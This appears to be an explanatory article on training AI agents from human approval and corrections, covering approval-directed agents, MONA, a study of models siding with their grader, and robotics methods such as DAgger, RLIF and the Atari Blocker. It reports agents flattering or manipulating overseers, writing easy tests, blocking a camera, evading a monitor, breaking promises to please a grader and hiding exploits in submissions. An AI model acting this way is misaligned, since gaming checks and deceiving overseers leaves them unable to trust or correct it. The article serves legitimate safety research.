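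In a more dangerous version of Yudkowsky's concern, a predictor might conclude from everyday examples that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, but get the quantity slightly wrong. The agent could then take an extreme action that no real overseer would approve of. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he takes up Yudkowsky's example of an AI that considers dismantling its user's brain to learn what the user wants. Predicting that the user would object takes very little knowledge of people.

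Christiano conceded that such errors may look obvious only because humans are good at predicting humans. Yudkowsky worried that tests on simple systems might not settle the disagreement before it mattered. A predictor can do well on test questions that resemble its training data and still fail in a new situation, and a powerful agent's own actions can create new situations.

### Gaining approval by persuasion

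An agent could also raise its ratings by changing the overseer's mind. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on which ratings it compares. Suppose the mailbox agent can send its owner either a plain report or a flattering one, and flattery makes the owner rate everything 0.2 higher.

| Action | Rating by the unflattered owner | Rating by the flattered owner |
|---|---|---|
| Send the plain report | 0.6 | 0.8 |
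| Send the flattering report | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the agent receives the owner's rating as a reward after acting, the plain report earns 0.6 and the flattering report earns 0.7, so the agent flatters. Christiano's agent instead compares how the same owner would rate both actions. The plain report rates 0.1 higher in either column, so the agent has no reason to flatter. This requires the overseer to sometimes rate actions that the agent did not take.

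The protection fails if persuasion reverses the order of the ratings. Suppose the overseer would rate honesty 0.9 and manipulation 0.1, but would rate them 0 and 1 after being manipulated. If the agent believes with probability p that it will manipulate the overseer, manipulation has an expected rating of 0.1 + 0.9p and honesty has 0.9 − 0.9p. The agent prefers manipulation once p exceeds about 0.44, so expecting to manipulate the overseer can lead it to do so. Christiano proposes keeping each action too small to contain a whole manipulation, and asking how the overseer would rate an action if the agent had not taken it.

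In *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) defends the same idea but rejects Christiano's methods for building such agents. The plan "brainwash the overseer" scores badly if today's overseer judges it, even though the brainwashed overseer would approve of it. Byrnes compares such agents to people who take pride in their honesty. They won't trick a friend they admire into thinking them honest, because they can imagine what the friend would think of the trick.

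Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build this into an AI. A person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so no human could review the plans of many AI systems. A learned substitute would have to review them instead, and its judgments might come to differ from the real overseer's. The substitute would also be limited by what the overseer knows, so it couldn't usefully rate a plan in some future branch of physics that the overseer has never heard of.

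### MONA

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", is a trainable version of the idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent a particular kind of reward hacking.

There are two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that earn a high return together but not separately. For example, an agent managing a mailbox might lose 10 points only when the mailbox's owner searches for a deleted message and finds nothing. The agent could switch off the search function and then delete everything. Switching off search earns nothing by itself, and deleting everything would normally bring penalties, but together they earn a high reward.

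Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such combinations because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. In state sᵢ, it favours the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where E stands for the expected value. MONA removes the later rewards and puts the overseer's forecast in their place:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent optimises over a short horizon, but the overseer can consider longer-term effects when giving approval.

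In the original mailbox example, an owner who foresees the later loss gives deleting the invoice an approval of −7.29. Deleting also earns 1 point immediately, so its total is −6.29, the same value that ordinary reinforcement learning finds. Filing the invoice totals 0.9, so the agent files it. But if the owner doesn't foresee needing the invoice, deleting it gets an approval of 0 and a total of 1, so the agent deletes it.

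In return, MONA gives the agent no reason to learn the search trick. The owner sees no use in switching off the search function, so this step earns no approval and no immediate reward. The owner doesn't have to suspect a trick, or even be able to recognise one. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the main advantage over the usual practice of changing the reward whenever someone notices bad behaviour.

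The MONA paper also proves a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. At step i, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state sᵢ, the immediate reward rᴵᵢ and the approval rᴬᵢ. It has no incentive to control later states and rewards because they don't appear in its objective.

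MONA still rewards the agent for the overseer's approval, so the objection about persuasion applies in a limited form. The agent has a reason to make its current action look better than it is, but not to spend several steps preparing the overseer to give high ratings later.

### The test-writing and camera experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that had to solve small programming problems in two steps. Gemini wrote ten tests for a problem, and another language model scored them from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct. Gemini then wrote a program and earned up to 1 point depending on how many of its own tests the program passed. Neither score measured how thoroughly the tests covered the problem.

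This left a loophole. For a problem about recognising prime numbers, for example, a model could write ten correct tests that all use non-primes, and a program that always answers "not prime" would pass them all. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the reward for the program towards the choice of tests.

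The ordinary models learned to write easy tests, and their measured reward rose, but their programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Models in both groups tried writing easy tests during training, but MONA did not reinforce this. The result is harder to generalise because Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to give training something to improve. They think this affected what it explored.

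The camera experiment used a much simpler agent on a small grid. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. It was supposed to deliver only one box, and a camera ended the run as soon as it detected a box going in. But the agent could push a box in front of the camera and then deliver two. The published version of the task allows 50 steps, so the step penalty is at most 0.5 in total. Delivering two boxes therefore earns at least 1.5 points, while delivering one earns less than 1. An agent that maximises total reward should block the camera if it can.

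*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from result files that DeepMind had released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of runs, and did the job as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the job as intended in 99.9 percent of runs. Heath also reran a simpler version of the experiment, in which the program calculates the value of every state instead of training a neural network.

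The approval in the camera task was nearly ideal because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the job properly. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to complete the task, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Even with large errors, they could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

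In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to get forbidden information past a monitor, but MONA did not. None of the three experiments used a human overseer. They therefore show that MONA works with a suitable source of approval, but leave open how often people would provide suitable approval.

### When approval depends on results

Reward hacking can return when approval is based on how a task turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tried this by having a frozen model, one that no longer learned, complete each task from the point the model being trained had reached. The result served as the approval. The model being trained quickly learned to leave hints that led the frozen model to a high-scoring but forbidden decision.

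Christiano had listed hindsight among the resources an overseer might use. This experiment suggests that hindsight is risky, because an overseer who rewards a good result also rewards any hidden trick that produced it. Farquhar and colleagues describe six sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the job personally | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
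| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may miss good actions whose purpose is unclear |
| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee a trick, expect it to succeed and rate it highly |
| The overseer finishes the job, in a simulation or for real, and the result counts | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
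| The agent finishes the job in a simulation | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the job for real | MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second source will often be the right choice. It requires less from the overseer than the first, since judging a plan is usually easier than producing it and carrying it out.

Heath tested an easier way to get approval, which is to predict it from examples. Two simple classifiers, trained on recorded behaviour, estimated whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and the difference between their estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9 percent of the time. These runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had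 only one run. An agent that usually fails to deliver one box has little chance to deliver two, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training could bring back either competence or cheating.

### The cost of limiting an agent to what its overseer can foresee

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the test-writing task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. This takes only one step and earns reward immediately. Developers can make the steps smaller so that each is easy to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping them well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. However, smaller steps give an overseer more to rate, and nobody knows how small they would have to be for a very capable agent.

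MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The standard example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn.

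AlphaGo could safely learn from surprising moves because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward is only a proxy, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or a reward hack, and an overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA rules out both. The agent loses little performance as a result when the overseer understands the task well, but a great deal when its value lies in finding what people have missed.

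Developers can combine results and approval by letting the agent count rewards for a fixed number of steps and using approval after that. Counting rewards over more steps generally makes the agent more capable but also gives it more room for multi-step reward hacking. Agents trained with MONA can still outperform humans at some tasks, because people can recognise good plans that they could not have devised.

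In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. An agent trained against an imperfect monitor may learn to evade it, which they compare to bacteria becoming resistant to a weak antibiotic. Multi-step reward hacking has since appeared in a leading model. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

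### Models that side with their grader

MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, but besides learning that behaviour, a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

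That makes the tendency hard to detect, so researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models on false information about what different parties wanted. One copy of a model was trained on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader preferred one style of code and the users or developers preferred another. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users' or developers'. Swapping both parties' preferences matters because a model trained only on the grader's preference might also attribute it to users.

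They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader wanted the task completed and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The odds of a broken promise were thus about 68 times as high under the first set of beliefs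 as under the second for the late version, and about twice as high for the early one.

Training that teaches a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preference. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compares two open models with versions that learned to tamper with tests during training by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. In one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

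Højmark and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. The invented documents may change a model in unintended ways, and most of the tasks were short. When they checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the model trained to please users put users ahead of the grader. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run.

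This study did not test approval training or compare short horizons with long ones, so it can't show whether a MONA model would side with its grader more or less than o3 did. It does show that the theorem about incentives leaves something out. The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, whereas Højmark and colleagues measured what a trained model had come to follow. Farquhar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but cannot guarantee that a model won't do it.

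The results of approval training depend largely on whose approval the model learns to follow. Christiano wanted an agent that does whatever its owner would approve of after long thought. But developers will often replace the owner with a cheaper substitute, such as Heath's classifiers or the language model that scored tests for MONA. A model that learns to seek the substitute's approval will act against the owner whenever it believes the two disagree. Researchers could measure this by training a model with MONA and then giving it documents in which the owner and the substitute approve of opposite things.

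## Learning from takeovers and corrections

A person intervenes when they block, correct or take over from an agent while it is running. This usually takes less foresight than approving an action in advance, because the person only has to notice that something is going wrong. Many methods for learning from interventions come from robotics, where someone often has to watch the machine during training anyway.

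### Four readings of one takeover

Suppose a car in training drives towards a parked van without slowing down, and the safety driver brakes hard. We can interpret the braking in at least four ways.

| What the takeover might mean | What the car should learn |
|---|---|
| The car's action was bad | Don't keep this speed so close to a van |
| The driver's action was better | Brake hard this close to a van |
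| The car should have avoided this situation | Slow down well before the van |
| The driver was only being cautious | Nothing, because the car would have stopped in time |

The recorded data are the same in all four cases. They contain the car's action, the driver's action and the moment the driver took over, but not what the car would have done next. As with praise and blame, the developer therefore has to decide how to interpret the takeover when choosing the algorithm. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard whenever it gets close to a van. A car that counts the takeover as a penalty can learn to slow down earlier, which nobody demonstrated. If the driver was only nervous, both cars learn to change behaviour that was fine.

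### Why copying errors grow, and what DAgger does about it

The simplest way to learn from a person's actions is to copy them. In behavioural cloning, an expert demonstrates the task, and supervised learning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. The weakness is that the demonstrations cover only the states the expert reaches.

Suppose a policy trained to copy an expert picks the wrong action with probability 0.001 in states the expert visited. If a mistake had no further consequences, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. But one mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. It then averages about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online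 Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that in general, with error rate ε, a task of T steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, copying can add up to T²ε to the expert's cost.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. In this way, the expert teaches the policy to recover from its own mistakes.

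With enough rounds, DAgger's added cost is at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the added cost grows only in proportion to T. When one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain copying's.

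Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person provided the correct steering and the kart could fall off the floating track anywhere. A policy that only copied the person's laps did not improve with more demonstrations, because the laps were all similar and never showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the DAgger policy never fell off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the copying policy often got stuck against obstacles because its expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away and never showed how to get free.

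### Letting the person take the wheel

DAgger suits a planning program better than a human driver. In one form, the expert steers, but the car only records the steering and doesn't follow it. In another, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the person or the policy controls the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people need to feel the effect of their actions to steer well. When control keeps switching, the car seems to respond late, so drivers overcorrect and their labels get worse.

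In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the person sees it entering a dangerous situation. The person then takes over and keeps control until they choose to hand it back. Only the actions taken during these recoveries become training data. This is the "better action" reading, and it doesn't treat the long stretches in which the person was content to let the car drive as evidence that its actions were good.

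Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on the task of weaving between parked cars on a road, in simulation and with a real car avoiding simulated obstacles. Each method started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and then had five rounds that added about 2,000 more. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying, as measured by collisions and how often the car left the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer corrections because the human driver seldom had to take over.

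Kelly and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly spot and respond to an unsafe situation.

### Counting a takeover as a penalty

People often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns from the timing of a takeover rather than the quality of the correction, and reads the takeover as "avoid this situation". Every step earns a reward of 0, except the step just before a takeover, which earns −1. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises the total reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action two steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.81, so the agent learns to avoid the actions that lead up to the error as well as the error itself.

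These rewards, like the labels of 0 and −1 for the robot by the door, are safe to add up over a long horizon, so the praise loop cannot arise. However, the agent earns the maximum whenever nobody takes over, even if it does nothing in front of a patient overseer or makes mistakes the overseer doesn't notice.

In simulation, RLIF could learn from experts who were very bad at the task. The table gives the results with the weakest experts, on a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference policy.

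| Simulated task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The timing of takeovers clearly mattered in the pen and walking tasks. In the hopping task, random takeovers also worked fairly well, so timing can't explain the whole improvement there.

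These experts acted badly but judged well. They usually took over when a separate scoring function rated their own action clearly above the agent's, and that function could be much better than their own play. When Luo and colleagues made it less accurate, the agent's results got worse. Their theory separates the two abilities. The learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_act) + δε/(1 − γ)

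where V* is the value of the best policy, V_judge the value of the policy implied by the expert's judgement, and V_act the value of the expert's own actions. The margin δ is how much worse an action must be before the expert steps in, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the expert's choices. For DAgger, the limit contains only V* − V_act in place of the minimum. A person who judges well but acts clumsily can therefore teach more through RLIF, provided that they take over in the way the theory assumes.

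The method also worked with a real operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 percent of the time.

### When people actually take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked the assumption about timing against real behaviour. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the researchers recorded about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers also trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every state and action.

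The robot's actions were about as good at the moments of takeover as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. Takeovers usually followed steps in which the estimated value of the robot's situation, a measure of its progress, had stalled or fallen. A method that attributes a takeover to the last action before it will therefore often single out an action no worse than usual.

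The corrections were also imperfect. They scored worse than planned demonstrations given through the same kind of human input, and the robots' final policies tended to select other, higher-valued actions in the same states. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that people and robots had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person who corrects the robot towards a grasp from the left may be disrupting a grasp from the right that would have worked.

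Their own method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to the actions that the person takes during a correction, so that the robot tries similar ones. A naive version would recreate the praise loop, because the robot would learn to get stuck in order to receive help and the bonus that comes with it. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's next action, while the other counts only success at the task and is used for all estimates of future value. The bonus therefore never raises the estimated value of the steps that led to the takeover. Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50 percent higher than competing methods.

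Teegavarapu and colleagues also built a simulated overseer that steps in when progress stalls. Tests with this overseer ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people, while tests with a simulated overseer that reacts to bad actions ranked them differently. The comparison covered only six algorithms and eight people, but it casts doubt on simulated results, like those in the table above, that are based on the assumption that people respond to single actions.

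### Storing corrections beside the robot's own experience

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, a method that doesn't rely on a single interpretation of a takeover. The operator first provides examples of success and failure, which are used to train a classifier to recognise a finished task in camera images. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

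During training, the operator watches and takes over with a hand-held 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or seems about to fail. The system keeps two stores of experience, one that starts with the demonstrations and one that starts empty. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so the robot trains on corrections more often than their share of the data would suggest. It doesn't have to copy them, because the learning algorithm estimates which actions lead to success and can favor a better action that the robot found by itself over a clumsy correction.

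Luo and colleagues compared this with imitation learning. For most tasks, they used HG-DAgger with a similar number of attempts and corrections. Each figure below comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Securing a cable in a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
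| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Across all tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7 percent of the time. The robots trained with HIL-SERL were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for imitation. Even after a perfect score in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

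Corrections mattered a great deal for some of these tasks and not at all for others. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48 percent of the time, never assembled the dashboard, and flipped the object every time. The Jenga robot received no live corrections because a person cannot usefully intervene while the whip is swinging. For the Jenga and flipping tasks, the baseline was trained only to imitate demonstrations, without HG-DAgger.

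The result is strong evidence that corrections speed up learning, but weaker evidence that they let a person decide how the robot behaves, since the goal came from the success classifier. By the end the operator no longer intervened, and the robot could depart from the operator's method wherever another succeeded more often or sooner.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) treated an intervention purely as a veto. They asked whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophic mistake, meaning an action the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. A penalty alone cannot achieve this, because the agent must make the mistake at least once to learn that it is bad.

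Their method has three phases. First, a person watches the agent play a slowed-down game, blocks each catastrophic action and substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then train a classifier, called the Blocker, on the person's decisions. They set it to block when uncertain, because a needless block does little harm and the method is meant to prevent catastrophes. Finally, the Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. In the experiments, two of the researchers supervised the agent for about four and a half hours per game.

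Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team defined some. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in each game.

The method worked completely in Pong and Space Invaders, where the agents played well and caused no catastrophes. The Pong Blocker even stopped agents that weren't used in its training, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents that were penalized but not blocked, and these never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because neural networks can forget what they learned earlier as they learn new things. Even after the agent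 had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30 percent, so it had to repeat the mistake from time to time to relearn to avoid it.

Oversight worked less well in Road Runner, where the agent could gain by dying. A player who dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's examples had not covered that position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and retrained it. This cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without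 oversight.

The agent did not model the Blocker. It only tried actions and repeated those that earned reward, but this amounted to a search for actions the Blocker failed to stop, and it continued long after the person had stopped watching.

### How much watching it would take

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time such a scheme needs as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

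The total was small only because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to oversee, because the person has to watch more harmless behaviour to see each error. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall off, the researchers estimate that oversight would take at least a year.

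"Trial without Error" suggests several ways to reduce the time people spend overseeing the agent. An agent could seek out catastrophes early in training, perhaps in a simulation, which lowers ρ. People could explain why an action is catastrophic, so that the Blocker needs fewer examples. Or the person could rest while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it reaches somewhere new. This last idea needs a program that decides when to call the person and never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

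### Who decides when the person steps in

In HG-DAgger, RLIF and HIL-SERL, the person decides when to take over. They can respond to anything they see, including dangers nobody thought to define, but they have to watch all the time, which makes it hard to supervise several robots at once. If the agent decides when to ask for help, the person can do other things between requests. But the agent needs a rule for when to ask, and the person sees only the situations that rule selects.

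An agent can ask for help when a state is unfamiliar or when failure looks likely. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) does both, and limits how much of the person's time it uses. HG-DAgger's method could be used to set the threshold for asking. It trains several networks and records how much they disagree whenever the driver takes over. The average over the latest quarter of takeovers is its estimate of how much disagreement is dangerous.

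Another trigger is stalled progress, which fits how people in the Q-OIL study intervened. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method in which the agent asks for help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. The agent must also have some of its budget left and wait for a while after each request.

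They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm picking up a cube, with a program in the role of the human.

| When the agent asked | Success | Requests per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 0.66 |

SPARQ needed half as many requests for help as constant asking, but asking at random did just as well. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think this is because the task is simple and help is useful at almost any moment. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could manage with less help, but not that stalled progress is a good signal for when to ask.

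A rule for requesting help can also depend on whether the help is likely to work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's rule on records of how useful past interventions had been and how well the robot had been doing alone. In live exploration missions with human teammates, the rule reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novices without making experts perform worse.

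All these rules share a limitation. The agent's own estimates trigger the request, so an agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask.

### Corrections that are only partly right

Several robot systems from 2026 take it for granted that corrections are imperfect, and try to work out which parts to trust. BEE, from Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, does this separately for each dimension of a movement. Someone plugging in a charger may always correct its sideways position in the same way but vary in how high they hold the cable. BEE trains a model to predict how the person would correct a planned movement and how much those corrections vary. It then measures how far the robot's action a departs from the predicted correction â:

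ρ = (1/D) × Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here D is the number of dimensions and σᵢ is the spread of the corrections in dimension i. A departure of 1 millimetre adds 4 to the sum where the spread is 0.5 millimetres, but only 0.04 where it is 5 millimetres. Training keeps ρ below a limit, so the robot stays close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and can depart further to improve where they vary.

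Zhao and colleagues started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. On three real tasks and one simulated one, the model alone succeeded 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 91.2 percent for BEE and 57.5 percent for RLT, an earlier method that trains on corrections without distinguishing their parts. On phone charging, RLT lowered the success rate from 90 to 58 percent, though it reached 97 percent with about three times as much data. BEE also needed less human control than RLT, 30.5 percent on average compared with 49.0 percent, but on the cloth-alignment task a person still intervened 65 percent of the time. If an operator consistently makes the same mistake, BEE will hold the robot closely to that mistake.

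OHP-RL, by Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), treats a takeover as a comparison in which the person preferred their own action to the one the robot proposed. Training moves the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly it does this, based on the estimated value of the person's action minus that of the robot's current choice. The weight follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, so its target is 0.5 when the two values are equal and rises as the difference grows in favour of the person's action.

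This can discount a person who was merely cautious, but the estimates of value come from the task's reward. If a person intervenes to prevent something that the reward leaves out, the robot may estimate that its own action was better and give the correction less weight, even though the correction adds most in such cases. In an example from Mo and colleagues, a robot earns its reward for pressing a bell. Without guidance, it often learned to rush in with sideways movements close to the bell, while people preferred a careful approach from above. With OHP-RL, the robot adopted the careful approach, so in this case at least the correction kept enough weight.

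### Replacing the person who intervenes

The Blocker took over a person's vetoes, and *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the remaining work, including the corrections. The system chooses among three controllers for the robot: the policy it is training, a program that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, and a program that assembles ready-made movements from the estimated positions of objects. It learns from experience which controller to use and is penalized slightly for using either program. It sometimes makes the policy work alone, because relying on a program that works well could hide how much the policy has improved. A person can still take over for safety.

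| System | Success over five real tasks | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL, which uses one demonstration for guidance and recovery | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene, the earlier version | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The last figure, less than 1 percent, leaves out the demonstrations, the definition of success and the programs that the helpers rely on, all of which people also supplied. Their influence moved from the moment when the agent acts to the preparation beforehand. The Blocker at least imitated a person's judgement about what was unacceptable, whereas UniIntervene++ intervenes when intervening is likely to help the task succeed. If people would object to a movement that succeeds, only the safety override can act on their objection.

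### From robots to office agents

DAgger's advice to collect corrections in the agent's own states also applies to language-model agents, because an agent that learns only from expert transcripts can go wrong in a situation that no expert would have got into. Office agents also have an advantage over robots, because their actions can usually be delayed. An agent can hold an email for an hour until its owner has read it, whereas a robot flipping an object can't pause it in mid-air. However, Saunders and colleagues note that slowing a computer task down for a person may make learning too slow to be practical.

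The differences mostly concern how errors appear. An operator can see a memory card miss its slot and correct the robot within seconds. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks no different from a correct one, and the owner of the mailbox may not discover the missing invoice for months. Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, which may result from an error hundreds of frames earlier. A method like RLIF also learns little from a late complaint. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a takeover shrinks to about 5 percent of its original size for an action 300 steps earlier.

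Many office errors are also hard to undo. DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert being able to recover from a wrong action with little loss, but nobody can recall a confidential file once a stranger has read it. Robot researchers can put the parts back, run the task again, and use a camera to check whether it worked. An email to a client can't be retried this way, and it would be hard to check with a classifier whether it was the right email to send.

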